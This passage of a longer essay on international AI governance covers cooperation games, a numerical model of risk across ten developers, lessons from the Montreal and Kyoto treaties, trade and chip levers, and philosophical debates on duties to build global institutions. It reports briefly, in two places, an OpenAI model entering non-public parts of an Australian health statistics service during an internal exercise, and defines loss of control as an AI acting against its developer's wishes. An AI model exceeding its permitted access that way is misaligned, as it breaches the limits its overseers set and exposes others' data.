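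However, a government may only be pretending to see no value in an agreement. Fearon suggests looking at what it does. Leaders trapped in a prisoner's dilemma should be unhappy about it and looking for ways to monitor and enforce an agreement that would get them out. By this test, the evidence in late 2026 is mixed. The United States and China have agreed to set up an alert channel, but neither that channel nor China's proposed AI organisation would check whether states comply with limits on development.

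AI seems to pose several problems that differ in how far states' interests align. An alert line would help both the United States and China without slowing either down. They may also share an interest in keeping the most dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, although they would still have to bargain over how. They may not yet agree that they would gain anything from limits on their own most advanced systems. A scientific panel could narrow that disagreement if it comes from uncertainty about the risks, but it would have less effect on a government that accepts the risks and expects to win the AI race.

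## What an agreement achieves when some states stay out

If most leading AI powers agreed on safety rules and a few states refused, the agreement could remove most of the danger or almost none of it, depending on how the efforts of different states combine. In the previous section's treaty model, each contribution adds the same benefit whatever the other states do. Some AI risks don't work that way, because one careless developer can undo the work of many careful ones.

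### Sums, weakest links and best efforts

*Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) uses climate change, polio and asteroids to show how the incentives to supply global public goods differ. Slowing climate change depends on the sum of what states do, so an agreement that only some states join still gives partial protection. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it comes from. If states that produce 60 percent of emissions cut theirs by half, the world total falls by 30 percent, provided that the others don't emit more.

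Eradicating polio depends on the weakest contributor. As long as the virus circulates in one country, travellers can carry it to others, and every country has to keep vaccinating. An agreement that leaves out one country may protect many people, but it does not eradicate the disease. Deflecting an asteroid, by contrast, depends on the best single effort, because one successful mission saves everybody, however many states stay out.

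People free ride less in some of these situations than in others. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer had players contribute one after another under each of the three rules. Free riding was lowest when the smallest contribution set the result and highest when the largest did. This makes sense because nobody can make up for a shirker in a weakest-link game, so the shirker loses along with everyone else. The finding would be encouraging for AI if a careless developer gained only what it saved on safety work. But a developer that skips safety tests may also overtake its rivals, and the theory doesn't account for that reason to shirk.

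Safety research is the AI case closest to a best single effort. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to keep a model from deceiving its operators and publishes it, every developer can use it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a possible joint project modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion experiment. The project would have its own computing power and engineers, and access to models through agreements with the leading developers. A few rich states could fund it without waiting for the rest. Rivals also have a selfish reason to share some results. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that a few prominent incidents anywhere could cause enough unease to deprive everyone of a technology's benefits. However, a discovery protects the world only if developers apply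 it, so protection again depends on the least careful developer.

Misuse is closer to the weakest-link case. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one capable model with poor safeguards, however many others would refuse. But if the members of an agreement have the best models and outsiders are a year behind, the members have a year to find and repair the weaknesses that an outsider's model will later help criminals exploit. An agreement among the states with the best models would therefore give them time to prepare, even if it could not prevent misuse permanently.

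Loss of control is harder to classify. It occurs when an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and the developer can't stop it. A single such system might harm every country, which suggests a weakest-link problem, but the number of developers taking the risk also matters.

### Ten developers and one outsider

Suppose that ten developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster over some period, and that one developer's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Each developer avoids disaster with probability 0.99, so all ten avoid it with probability 0.99^10, or about 0.904. The chance that at least one causes a disaster is therefore about 9.6 percent.

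| Situation | Total risk |
|---|---|
| All ten developers at 1% | 9.6% |
| Nine cut their risk to 0.1%, one stays at 1% | 1.9% |
| Nine cut their risk to 0.1%, one rises to 10% | 10.8% |
| All ten cut their risk to 0.1% | 1.0% |

If one developer stays out and carries on as before while the other nine become ten times as safe, the total risk still falls from 9.6 to 1.9 percent, which is most of the reduction a complete agreement would achieve. But if the outsider also becomes ten times as risky, the total risk ends up slightly higher than with no agreement. The outsider's risk would have to reach about 8.7 percent to cancel the reduction made by the other nine.

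Assuming that developers fail independently is a strong assumption. They copy each other's methods, and a flaw in a common method could cause them all to fail at once. In the extreme case, where either all ten fail or none does, the total in the first row would be 1 percent instead of 9.6. Such correlation would not help in the third row, though, because the total cannot be lower than the risk from the most dangerous developer.

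The example also suggests that extra safety money would do the most good if spent on the outsider. In the third row, if the nine careful developers eliminated their remaining risk, the total would fall only from 10.8 to 10 percent. If they instead helped the outsider return to 1 percent, the total would fall to 1.9 percent. Rich countries pay for polio vaccination abroad for a similar reason. The next section considers the moral question of whether careful developers owe this help or may stop at doing their own share.

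### How outsiders can undo members' efforts

An agreement may make the states outside it riskier. Strict rules in member states raise the cost of working there, so some of the work moves to places with laxer rules. Environmental researchers have studied this kind of displacement in detail. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* cites research on forest conservation, where protecting one area can shift damage elsewhere. Broad international collaboration generally reduced the displacement.

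When states' contributions add up, displacement usually cancels only part of the gain. If members cut 10 units of pollution and outsiders add 4, pollution still falls by 6 units. With AI, displacement could outweigh the benefit of the rules, because the work that moves may also become more dangerous. If one of the nine careful developers in the example moved to a lax jurisdiction and its risk rose from 0.1 to 10 percent, two developers would now be at 10 percent, and the combined risk would rise from 10.8 to 19.6 percent.

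Frontier developers can't easily move all their work abroad. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) notes that training the largest models relies on huge, visible and expensive infrastructure and a regular supply of the newest chips. A company would need years to rebuild that there. Its researchers could leave much sooner, and someone could copy a finished model in far less time than it took to train.

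Members can lose ground even if no one relocates. While a company in a member state waits for its safety tests, customers may buy from a competitor outside the agreement, and that money helps pay for the competitor's next model. Governments know this before they sign. Roberts and colleagues report that some industry figures have used talk of an arms race to argue for both more public funding and less regulation at home. An agreement could also lead some outsiders to slow down. A developer that was hurrying only because it feared being overtaken might take more time once its rivals did, as in the assurance game. This seems more likely for a developer that already worries about its own systems than for one that sees a chance to take the lead.

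### How the Montreal Protocol gained universal membership

Twenty-four countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every UN member later ratified it. The treaty restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals between members and non-members to discourage production from moving to non-members. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* explains that a manufacturer could still move its factory to a country outside the treaty, but it would then lose its customers in member countries.

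The trade restrictions also changed the choice facing each government. When the agreement had few members, a country outside it could still trade with most of the world. As more joined, its remaining market shrank, until it stood to lose more by staying out than by joining. *Earth stewardship* describes this as a change from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination problem, in which a state prefers to take part as long as enough others do. There is some evidence that this happened. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) cites a study by Wagner which found that early adoption by some countries caused others to follow.

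If each state waits for others to join an agreement, too few may ever join. To avoid this, the Montreal Protocol was to take effect only after ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986. A government could therefore ratify early without fear of bearing the costs in a group too small to be effective.

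Poorer countries needed another incentive to join. They had caused little of the damage, and cheap refrigeration mattered to their development. The protocol gave them an extra ten years to comply, and in 1990 the members added a fund to cover the additional costs of switching to substitutes. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, and the members promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developed countries phased out CFCs, the best-known of the chemicals, by 1995, and the rest of the world followed by 2010.

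It is hard to say how much each provision contributed, because scientists agreed on the cause of the problem, industry had reasonable substitutes, and the industrial countries wanted a ban anyway. The trade measures and the fund seem to have mattered most for poorer countries. Paying them was relatively cheap, because their governments had no strategic reason to want CFCs and only needed an affordable alternative.

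States used similar pressure against oil pollution at sea. The MARPOL agreement set a technical standard for tankers, and coastal states had an incentive to refuse entry to ships that did not meet it. Shipowners registered in countries outside the agreement still needed access to members' ports, so the standard spread even to owners whose governments cared little about it.

### Why Kyoto achieved less

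The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits for industrial countries but did not restrict trade with countries that stayed out. Developing countries, including China, had no binding limits. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

A ratification threshold protects a treaty's early members, but it also gives bargaining power to any state needed to reach it. The Kyoto Protocol required ratification by at least 55 states, including industrial countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Without the United States, which accounted for about 36 percent, the treaty could not take effect unless Russia joined with its 17 percent. Russia could therefore ask for something in return. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization, and President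 Putin promised the same day to speed up ratification. The treaty took effect in February 2005.

Kyoto's penalty for breaking the rules was weak. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess, plus 30 percent, in the next period. But it could avoid this by leaving, and Canada, which was far above its limit, announced its withdrawal in 2011. Most of the countries that remained bound by their targets met them, helped by the collapse of heavy industry in the former communist states and by emission credits bought abroad. World emissions still rose. *Pessimism and Optimism in the Debate on Climate Change* quotes Røgeberg and colleagues, who called Kyoto "a largely ineffective treaty".

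Payments can be designed to prevent such exits. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* distinguishes three things a treaty has to reward: joining with a serious commitment, staying in, and doing what was promised. The paper proposes a common fund that pays members back for the emissions they cut. A state that leaves would lose its future refunds, whereas a single payment for signing would give it no reason to stay. An AI fund could work the same way, giving members a new share of computing time each year after inspectors confirm that they have kept to the rules.

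### Climate clubs

In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed that states concerned about the climate form a club. Members would adopt a common carbon price and charge a tariff on imports from everyone else. Using trade to apply pressure is tempting because states find it easier to cooperate on trade than on public goods. If a state breaks a trade deal, its partner can raise tariffs against that state alone, but nobody can withhold a stable climate from a single free rider.

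Nordhaus modelled a world of fifteen regions with tariffs from zero to 10 percent. Without a tariff, the regions did little more than they would have done alone. A small tariff could support a large club at a modest carbon price, but high prices were much harder to sustain. Depending on the tariff and the carbon price, all, some or none of the regions joined, and when all of them joined, no member had to charge the tariff.

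This result depends on the assumption that outsiders promise in advance not to retaliate with tariffs of their own. Barrett and Dannenberg object that such a promise is not credible, because states hold back from imposing tariffs mainly when they expect others to respond in kind. They find that when outsiders may retaliate, a club creates a coordination problem at best.

A simple example with twenty identical states shows how that works. Each member contributes to a public good and loses 3 after counting the benefit it gets from its own contribution. Members trade freely with each other, and so do outsiders, but members and outsiders impose tariffs on each other, and a state loses 0.5 for each trading partner affected. If thirteen other states have joined, a state that stays out loses 13 × 0.5, or 6.5. If it joins, it loses 3 in trade with the six remaining outsiders and 3 on the public good,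 or 6 in total, so it is better off joining. If only twelve others have joined, it loses 6 by staying out and 6.5 by joining, so it stays out.

In this example, the club grows to include every state if it starts large enough, and otherwise loses all its members. A rule that the agreement takes effect only with fourteen members would protect those who sign first. But no club would last if each tariff war cost a state only 0.15, because even a state facing nineteen members would lose 2.85 by staying out, less than the 3 it would lose by joining.

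Barrett and Dannenberg also tested clubs in the laboratory, with groups voting on whether to link trade to the public good. In one version, a single vote could impose the link on everybody, while in the other the link needed a majority large enough to pass the tipping point. Groups tried the link more often when one vote was enough, but it also failed more often. Overall, players did better when a majority had to agree, especially if the gains from trade were small compared with those from the public good. A laboratory game leaves out alliances, domestic politics and much else, but the result counts against one government starting a trade fight and hoping others will follow.

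### Market access as a lever for AI

In September 2018, President Macron told the UN General Assembly that states should sign no more trade agreements with powers that don't respect the Paris climate agreement. He applied the same idea to AI at Bridgetown, where he proposed opening markets only to those who accept the principles of the Paris Call (allAfrica, 2026).

France had announced the call two weeks before that summit, on 9 November 2026. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers that sign it promise to publish the known capabilities, limits and risks of their models and to let qualified independent experts evaluate them. They also promise to build in ways to interrupt a model and to strengthen their internal oversight. Governments promise to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm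 that crosses borders. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French communiqué gave no timetable and no sanctions for breaking these promises. Macron's proposal would penalise those that stay out, but not those that sign and then do nothing.

France could not carry out the proposal alone, because the European Union sets trade policy and most product rules for its members. No official EU representative was on the list of participants at the meeting that produced the call, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. If the EU did adopt the condition, it could affect American companies even without Washington's agreement, much as port rules affected foreign shipowners. Roberts and colleagues mention the "Brussels effect", by which EU regulation shapes the rules companies follow elsewhere. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft took part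 in the November meeting.

Shutting out a frontier model would hurt Europe more than banning CFC imports hurt the members of the Montreal Protocol, who had good substitutes. Europe depends heavily on American models and learned in June 2026 how quickly it could lose them, when the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest systems. Macron then pleaded with Washington not to keep the most advanced AI to itself, according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI and Democracies to Cooperate* (2026). A government that has just asked for access to these models can't easily threaten to ban them.

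A sales condition would also miss some of the most serious risks. An inspector can check a tanker when it arrives in port, but a model can cause damage before its developer sells it. An OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. A sales condition would have helped in that case only if it also covered how the company trains and tests its models.

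### Chips as a lever, and the risk of a rival bloc

Restrictions on chips take effect before a developer has trained a dangerous model. Belfield proposes that only states whose regulation of AI developers has been certified should be able to import the most advanced chips. The supply chain makes this possible because, by his count, many steps in producing AI chips involve only one to three companies in the world. By comparison, each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A group of states that controlled one such step in chip production could deny outsiders the chips they badly need. The restrictions would become less effective if developers learned to train equally capable models with far fewer chips, or if a state outside the group built its own supply chain.

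Excluding states from an agreement gives them a reason to develop AI outside it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) criticises countries for putting their own security and interests above global common goods when they use export controls and technological blockades. An excluded government may conclude that safety rules are a pretext for keeping it behind. It may then invest in its own chips and models, share them with other excluded states, and set its own standards.

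Even allies respond to restrictions by seeking alternatives. After the American restriction in June, Macron promised more money for France's own AI industry in case international cooperation broke down. In December he and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, brought together eight European companies, including Airbus, Siemens and the chip-equipment maker ASML, which pledged joint projects to make Europe more independent in AI, according to Enikos' *Μακρόν και Γέτεν κινητοποιούν οκτώ βιομηχανικούς κολοσσούς* (2026). European governments are unlikely to abandon safety cooperation as a result. China has a stronger motive to build alternatives, and the two sides would be more likely to stop exchanging safety information.

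The ten-developer example gives a rough idea of the stakes. If the nine careful developers' governments leave the outsider alone, its risk stays at 1 percent and the total risk is 1.9 percent. If they threaten it with exclusion and the threat works, the outsider joins and the total falls to 1.0 percent. If the threat fails, the outsider breaks off contact and rushes ahead with a risk of 10 percent, which raises the total to 10.8 percent. The threat would have to work about 91 percent of the time to match the expected risk of leaving the outsider alone.

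Defenders of export controls would dispute the starting point. If the outsider was going to reach 10 percent anyway, threatening it risks little. If losing access to chips prevents it from building frontier systems at all, exclusion reduces the risk it poses even when it never joins. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether an excluded state would fall too far behind to be dangerous, or would catch up with less caution and less contact with everyone else. Chip controls could well produce the first outcome for some years and the second after that.

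The order in which a club uses rewards and penalties may matter too. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* modelled climate cooperation and found that institutions did best by offering only rewards while few parties cooperated, then switching to penalties once enough did. According to the paper, states probably could not follow this plan in climate agreements, because penalties between states are so hard to implement. For AI, rewards are difficult too. Xinhua reported that participants in Bridgetown proposed shared regional pools of GPUs. These might attract states with little computing power, but they would not interest China, which already has plenty. China would care much more about access to the most advanced chips. The United States is restricting those chips because it fears what China would build with them, so it would want reliable inspections before offering them as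 a reward for joining.

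## Who has a duty to build an institution that does not exist

A government that refuses to help build a global AI body may be acting in its own interest, for the strategic reasons already described. The refusal is also wrong only if the government had a duty to help. Philosophers have studied this question mostly in debates about world poverty. They concluded that a duty requires someone who can carry it out, and that there may be no one who can do so on a world scale.

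### Justice without an agent

Suppose justice requires that everyone in the world have enough to live on. No single person can bring that about. People can give money away, but they can't control what millions of others do in response, so they can't tell whether their gifts will add up to a just distribution. A capable state can do much more within its borders, because it can assign taxes and tasks and expect most citizens to comply. Laura Valentini therefore holds, in *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances*, that principles of distributive justice bind institutions first and individuals only indirectly. Even a state has such a duty only if it would be likely enough to succeed if it tried, which rules out a failed state.

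No institution has that capacity for the whole world. Most philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Some conclude that worldwide principles of justice do not yet require anything of anyone, and Valentini's clearest examples are Thomas Nagel and Saladin Meckled-Garcia. This leaves what she calls a normative gap, in which people can use the principles to judge that the world is in a bad state but can't name an agent that is failing in its duty.

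The governance of advanced AI seems to have a similar gap. Many people think somebody ought to check every frontier developer in the world for dangerous systems, but no existing body has the power to do so. If "ought" implies "can", none is violating a duty by not inspecting them all.

One reply is that people who lack an institution can build one. The American philosopher John Rawls held that everyone has a "natural" duty of justice, meaning a duty people have without having agreed to anything. This duty requires them to support the just institutions that apply to them and to "further just arrangements not yet established". If every party did its share, the missing institution would come into existence.

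### How other people's failure can cancel a duty

Valentini objects that this reply assumes people are willing to do their share, when unwillingness is a large part of why the institution doesn't exist. She compares three cases. Sweden Plus is an imaginary state that fully secures its citizens' social and economic rights, so they satisfy the natural duty by obeying the law. The United Kingdom is legitimate and capable but does less than it could, and she cites an official estimate that 4.6 million people there live in persistent poverty. In the Global Arena, meaning the whole world, no institution could secure everyone's rights.

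She imagines a university with rigid contracts to examine what reform requires when some people shirk. When a lecturer is unexpectedly absent, nobody covers, so the university cancels classes and returns marks late. Seventy percent of the staff campaign for new contracts that would solve the problem, and the other 30 percent do nothing. The 70 percent could still win the reform with some extra but manageable effort.

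Valentini thinks it would be good of them to make the effort, but that they don't owe it to the students. The students have a complaint against the university and the 30 percent. Her answer changes if everyone at the university understands that colleagues cover for each other. If Tom can't attend an important meeting about reforming the marking system, and his colleague Sam refuses to go in his place, Sam fails to do something he owes. On her view, a duty of justice to do more than one's share comes from a contract or a role, however great the need.

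This argument relies on a distinction between justice and beneficence. If Carl, who is disabled, has paid Jenny's company to deliver his meals, he can demand them, and the state may force her to deliver. If Jenny comes across a hungry Carl while travelling abroad, she ought to feed him, but from her own resources. He can ask her for food but not demand it, and forcing her to provide it would be at least partly wrong. Critics reply that severe poverty is much more serious than late marks. Valentini answers that high stakes make a duty weightier but don't give anyone the right to demand that others fulfil it.

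Shirking on a larger scale can remove the duty altogether. Suppose that 70 percent of the British population won't do their share of reform. John, a shopkeeper, could set aside part of his income for the cause and put off refurbishing his shop. But reform needs a critical mass of supporters, and he can be virtually certain it won't get one, so his money would be wasted. Valentini considers it inefficient and unfair to insist that he pay. She accepts the uncomfortable implication that the more injustice results from people's shirking, the less each of them is obliged to do as a matter of justice.

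She limits this conclusion in several ways. John is excused only if a reasonable person in his position could foresee failure with a high degree of certainty. Unless the effort is manifestly pointless, he should also signal that he is willing to take part, because people who would all have helped might otherwise conclude from each other's silence that nobody would. Someone partly to blame for the injustice may have to campaign even without hope of success, if that is the most credible way to express regret. Finally, the money John saves by not paying for reform increases what beneficence requires of him. Giving more than £200 to Oxfam would have been a considerable sacrifice if he had already paid for reform, but now he can easily afford to give more, and he should.

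### The world as a whole

In the British case, people can at least blame the state, but the Global Arena has no equivalent. Valentini supposes that Denmark fails to contribute its share to a just global institution, and that the United States could still create the institution by doing a little more than its own share. She concludes that the United States has no duty of justice to do so. It could have such a duty only through a role in an organisation whose members cover for each other, and that organisation does not exist yet. UN membership doesn't create such a role, because the UN is a loose organisation of states, many of them hostile to each other. The United States may still have a duty of beneficence. If it steps in, those who escape poverty should be grateful to it, and their complaint is against Denmark.

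When most states are unwilling to do their share, a state may no longer have even the duty to do its own. In another of her examples, a small country sets aside a considerable part of its budget for a global authority and delays infrastructure improvements. The other states then pull out, and the money is wasted. If the country could have foreseen this, it had no duty to contribute.

Valentini illustrates the resulting gap with a story in which a boulder traps a couple in a cave. Tourists picnicking nearby could easily move the boulder together, but none is willing to help, and each knows the others are unwilling. One person pushing alone would achieve nothing and might do harm. By the time a rescue team frees the couple, lack of oxygen has damaged their brains.

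She argues that none of the tourists violated a duty to push, because each had that duty only if the others would push too. In her view they are still bad people, like a man who would let a child drown but never comes across one. But none of them is individually responsible for the injuries, and there is no group agent to blame instead. She doesn't think the UN can be blamed for failing to achieve global justice either, because even if it is an agent, it lacks the capacity to do so.

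### Taking up the slack

Philosophers disagree about what people owe once they have done their own share and others have not. David Miller imagines five people drowning in a lake and five bystanders, each able to help. Justice requires each bystander to save one person. If one bystander walks away, Miller thinks any duty the others have to save the last person is humanitarian rather than a duty of justice, because forcing someone who has already done a fair share to do more seems unjustifiable. Liam Murphy holds more generally that morality can't demand a greater sacrifice from people who comply than it would if everyone complied.

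These views would affect an AI fund like the one Guterres has proposed, which has a target of $3 billion. Suppose that thirty rich countries owe $100 million each and nine of them refuse to pay. On Murphy's view, the other twenty-one may stop at $100 million, which would leave the fund with $2.1 billion. Each of them would have to pay about $43 million more to reach the target.

Anja Karnein and Zofia Stemplowska reach different conclusions from Miller's, and Karnein explicitly defends a duty to take up the slack. A natural argument for their side is that the rescuers should settle questions of fairness among themselves. The last swimmer has done nothing to weaken his claim to help, and it would be strange if he lost it because a bystander behaved badly. The rescuer who has to go in twice can complain to the bystander who left. Michael Kates also thinks people may have to do more than their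 fair share to meet others' urgent needs, but he counts this as justice, whereas Valentini counts it as beneficence.

She allows that it may be right, all things considered, to force a bystander who has already saved one person to save another. But she holds that whoever forces the bystander still wrongs them and should apologise, and that the person who walked away should ideally pay compensation. She and Miller can therefore agree with their critics that somebody should save the last swimmer, while disagreeing about who can demand the rescue and whether others may enforce it.

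That question also affects the trade penalties in the previous section. If a state refuses to do its share for an AI agreement, members could defend a tariff against it as enforcing what it owes. On Valentini's account, that defense would not cover a tariff against a state that has done its share and declines to pay for others.

The nine careful developers in the earlier example face the same issue, because they could remove most of the total risk by helping a reckless competitor become safer. Murphy's limit would let them stop at making their own systems safe. Valentini's view suggests that they should help if the cost is reasonable, but that the people at risk could demand action only from the competitor. On Kates's view, those people might have a claim on the careful developers as well. The careful developers are also not quite bystanders, because each adds a small risk of its own.

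### Whether humanity can owe an institution

If no single state owes the world an AI body, the international community may not owe it one either. Stephanie Collins argues in *Collective Responsibility and International Relations* that the international community, understood as a collection of states, cannot have duties. She assumes that only moral agents can have duties, and a group without its own decision-making procedure is not an agent. The Security Council has such a procedure, but the international community does not. Officials still often speak as if the international community could bear responsibility. In a 1999 report on the fall of Srebrenica, the Bosnian town where Serb forces killed thousands of people in a supposed safe area, the UN said that "the international community as a whole" must accept its share of responsibility.

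Collins argues that humanity can't have a duty to become an agent, even if it could become one. If becoming an agent is an action, only an agent can perform it, so humanity would already have to be one. If it isn't an action, it is something that happens to humanity, and humanity can't have a duty to do it. Collins also denies that a duty belongs to a group just because it involves several people. If one person owes another $10, repaying the money requires the two to interact, but the duty to repay does not belong to the pair.

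In *From Global Collective Obligations to Institutional Obligations*, Bill Wringe (2014) argues that humanity as a whole has obligations. He asks who should help a starving woman in a failed state. Her neighbours may be starving too, and her government may lack both resources and control of the territory. If nobody has a duty to help her, it seems she has no right to food, although people in luckier countries do. She would lose the right's protection just when she needed it most. Wringe avoids this result by assigning the duty, as a last resort, to everyone now alive, taken together.

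Wringe denies that a group must be an agent to have an obligation. He thinks it is enough that some agents are answerable for whether the group meets it, and the members of humanity can be answerable in this way. He also argues that a group that could organise itself is already able, in the relevant sense, to do what it could do once organised. In *Global Collective Obligations, Just International Institutions And Pluralism*, he compares such a group to students at the start of a semester. The students can't yet answer the final exam questions, but they can learn to by the time they sit the exam, so a student on a scholarship may well have an obligation to pass.

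Holly Lawford-Smith objects that some groups can't organise themselves in practice. Her example is the German army under Hitler, which could have brought him down only if its members had been able to coordinate. Wringe replies that the army as an institution was plausibly to blame even if no individual soldier was. This reply gives less support to his case that humanity has a duty, because an army already has commanders and a structure that humanity lacks.

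Anne Schwenkenbecher (2013), in *Joint Duties and Global Moral Obligations*, criticises an earlier version of Wringe's theory. Wringe had compared humanity to children who ought to be quiet in a theatre, but whose parents have to make sure they are. She replies that parents can have a duty to teach their children respect, but cannot have a duty that someone else be quiet. In her view, Wringe confuses the group's duty to solve a problem with the members' duties to contribute. He answers that the two are distinct but connected, because the group's duty explains why the members have theirs.

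### Duties to take the first steps

Both sides agree on much of what this means in practice. Collins denies that humanity can owe anything, but she thinks that members of an unorganised group, and sometimes outsiders, can each have a duty to take steps towards turning the group into an agent that can deal with the problem. She introduced these "collectivisation duties" in *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013). For AI, that would mean a separate duty for each government to help found a capable body, rather than one duty for the international community.

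Wringe reaches a similar conclusion from humanity's obligations. When a group has a stringent obligation that it is unlikely to meet without organisation, each member should promote suitable forms of organisation, as far as it can. An obligation is stringent if failing to meet it would lead to many significant violations of basic rights. Lesser obligations, such as preventing litter, therefore create no duty to found a world state. Wringe writes that his account, unlike Collins's, leaves open whether several organisations would do the job better than one.

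The members' obligations are only pro tanto, meaning that other considerations can outweigh them. Wringe concedes that they are probably weak when other members are unlikely to act. This brings him close to Valentini, who thinks the duty disappears once failure is foreseeable. The difference could still matter to a government with money to spare, since even a weak duty may be enough to require a cheap step.

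A duty to help found an organisation does not include a duty to make it succeed. Schwenkenbecher points out that once a group agent exists, no single member controls its decisions. A government could therefore fulfil its moral duty to help set up an AI inspectorate even if the other members later misused it.

Schwenkenbecher holds that each party must do its part until it has reason to believe that the goal has been achieved or that others whose help is necessary won't contribute. If three parties all announce that they won't take part, each seems to free the other two from this duty. She rejects this outcome because each must at least try to persuade the others, within reasonable limits. On this view, the tourists outside the cave did fail in a duty if they never tried to change each other's minds.

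Conditional promises may not be enough to start cooperation. If two governments each say "I will if you will", both can keep their word by waiting forever. The philosopher Robert Goodin suggests that each should also promise to act if the other has made that first promise. Suppose the United States and China have both made both promises about admitting inspectors. Because China has promised to admit them if the United States does, the second American promise requires the United States to admit them. China must then do the same. Neither has to risk making an unconditional offer.

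### Coordination without a prior authority

A government that accepts a duty to take steps still has to decide which steps. Jelena Belić (2018) notes in *On the State's Duty to Create a Just World Order* that there are several morally equivalent ways to reform the world order and no global authority to choose between them. Many supporters of global institutions believe that states need an authority to coordinate them, but if they are right, states would need one before they could create the first.

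Belić argues that everyone has the duty as a member of humanity, but that fulfilling it doesn't require billions of people to act together. Individuals fulfil it mainly by authorising other agents to act for them, and at present they can authorise only states. States can then coordinate through conventions, which are patterns of behaviour that each party prefers to follow as long as the others do. Drawing on the philosophers David Hume and David Lewis, she argues that a convention can emerge without anyone in charge if the parties have that preference and there are a limited number of options, some of which stand out.

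Belić believes that people without a government could have created one gradually in this way. States already have something similar in customary international law, the rules that arise from what states generally do and accept as law. She treats it as a convention about how to make rules that bind all states. Where a practice stands out and helps states meet the demands of justice, their duty is no longer vague, and a state that fails to use the practice violates that duty. A single powerful state may even have started the practice, although she wants limits on how such a state uses its power.

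Testing advanced models before release could become a practice of this kind. A few countries have institutes that do it, and others could adopt the same tests instead of designing their own. The similar testing and common vocabulary that Guterres requested would not need a new authority either. But a convention requires each party to prefer conforming if the others conform, which is true in the assurance game but not in the prisoner's dilemma. States may therefore agree on how to test a model much sooner than they agree to delay the release of one that fails.

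Customary law is also a weak basis for such a duty because a state that persistently objects while a rule is forming can usually avoid being bound by it. The Trump administration has already publicly rejected global regulation of AI.

### What changes when the problem is AI

Valentini wrote about poverty, and parts of her argument apply less well to AI. She thinks most parties may reasonably expect their efforts to build global institutions to have little effect, but makes an exception for actors as influential as China or the United States. Those two countries hold most of the world's computing power for AI, so neither can say that its decision makes no difference. If both refuse to take part, a small state that pays for an inspectorate may be in the same position as John with his shop.

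Washington and Beijing also have a better chance of acting together than humanity does. Schwenkenbecher describes five passers-by at a car crash who secure the road, call an ambulance and pull out the driver. She thinks they have a joint duty to save him because they can easily talk, agree on a goal and see whether the others are helping. The world's population can't do this, but she allows that smaller groups within it may have such duties, and that those best able to start joint action have the strictest duties. Washington and Beijing already talk to each other about AI, but each would need verification to see what the other is doing.

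Unlike the tourists, who were safe outside the cave, those with a duty to act on AI are also under threat themselves. A government that ignores a serious AI risk leaves its own people in danger. A capable state owes its citizens protection, and they can demand it. Belić cites Miriam Ronzoni's argument that states must create global institutions if citizens can't otherwise meet their obligations to each other under present global conditions. By similar reasoning, an American or Chinese citizen could demand that her government seek an AI agreement for her own protection, whether or not humanity can have duties. This makes the normative gap narrower than it is for poverty, but governments that share the danger are still tempted to free ride.

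Valentini's examples are also mainly about failing to help, while a government that lets its developers run unsafe systems may be exposing people abroad to harm. Thomas Pogge has argued that citizens of rich countries harm the global poor by sustaining unjust institutions, and so have a duty to reform them. The link to harm could be more direct for AI, as when an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian government service.

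A duty not to endanger others still holds when a rival endangers them too, and one party's restraint can still reduce the total risk. In the earlier example of ten developers with a 1 percent risk each, a single developer that cuts its risk to 0.1 percent lowers the total from 9.6 to 8.7 percent. This supports a state's duty to control its own developers, but it supports a duty to build a global body only if national controls are not enough.

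Finally, on Valentini's account, governments still have duties because they can't yet be certain enough that the others would refuse. Washington opposes global regulation, but it has also agreed to an alert channel with China, and a future administration may take another view. China has called for coordination, though nobody knows whether it would accept inspectors. Each government therefore still has reason to signal what it would do. For example, each could name the inspections it would allow if the other allowed the same ones. Until one of them makes such an offer and the other refuses it, neither can claim to know that the other would say no.

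A government may sincerely believe that the danger is small. Schwenkenbecher's *The Epistemology of Group Duties* suggests starting with what the parties know when deciding what they owe together. On that approach, governments that disagree about the risk may not yet have a joint duty to found an inspectorate, but they could already have a joint duty to investigate the risk. The UN's scientific panel could then change governments' duties as well as their beliefs. After the panel's warning of catastrophic harm, a government that still pleads ignorance should be able to say what is wrong with the evidence.

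## Whether an organisation like the United Nations can act as a collective agent

If states created a strong global body for AI, people would expect it to examine models and order a developer to stop if it judged a model too dangerous. They would blame the body if it did nothing. In both cases they would be treating it as a group agent, with aims and actions of its own. But an international organisation might only be a place where governments meet and bargain, in which case the duties and the blame would belong to the governments alone. Most of the debate about which description is right concerns the United Nations.

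### What makes a group an agent

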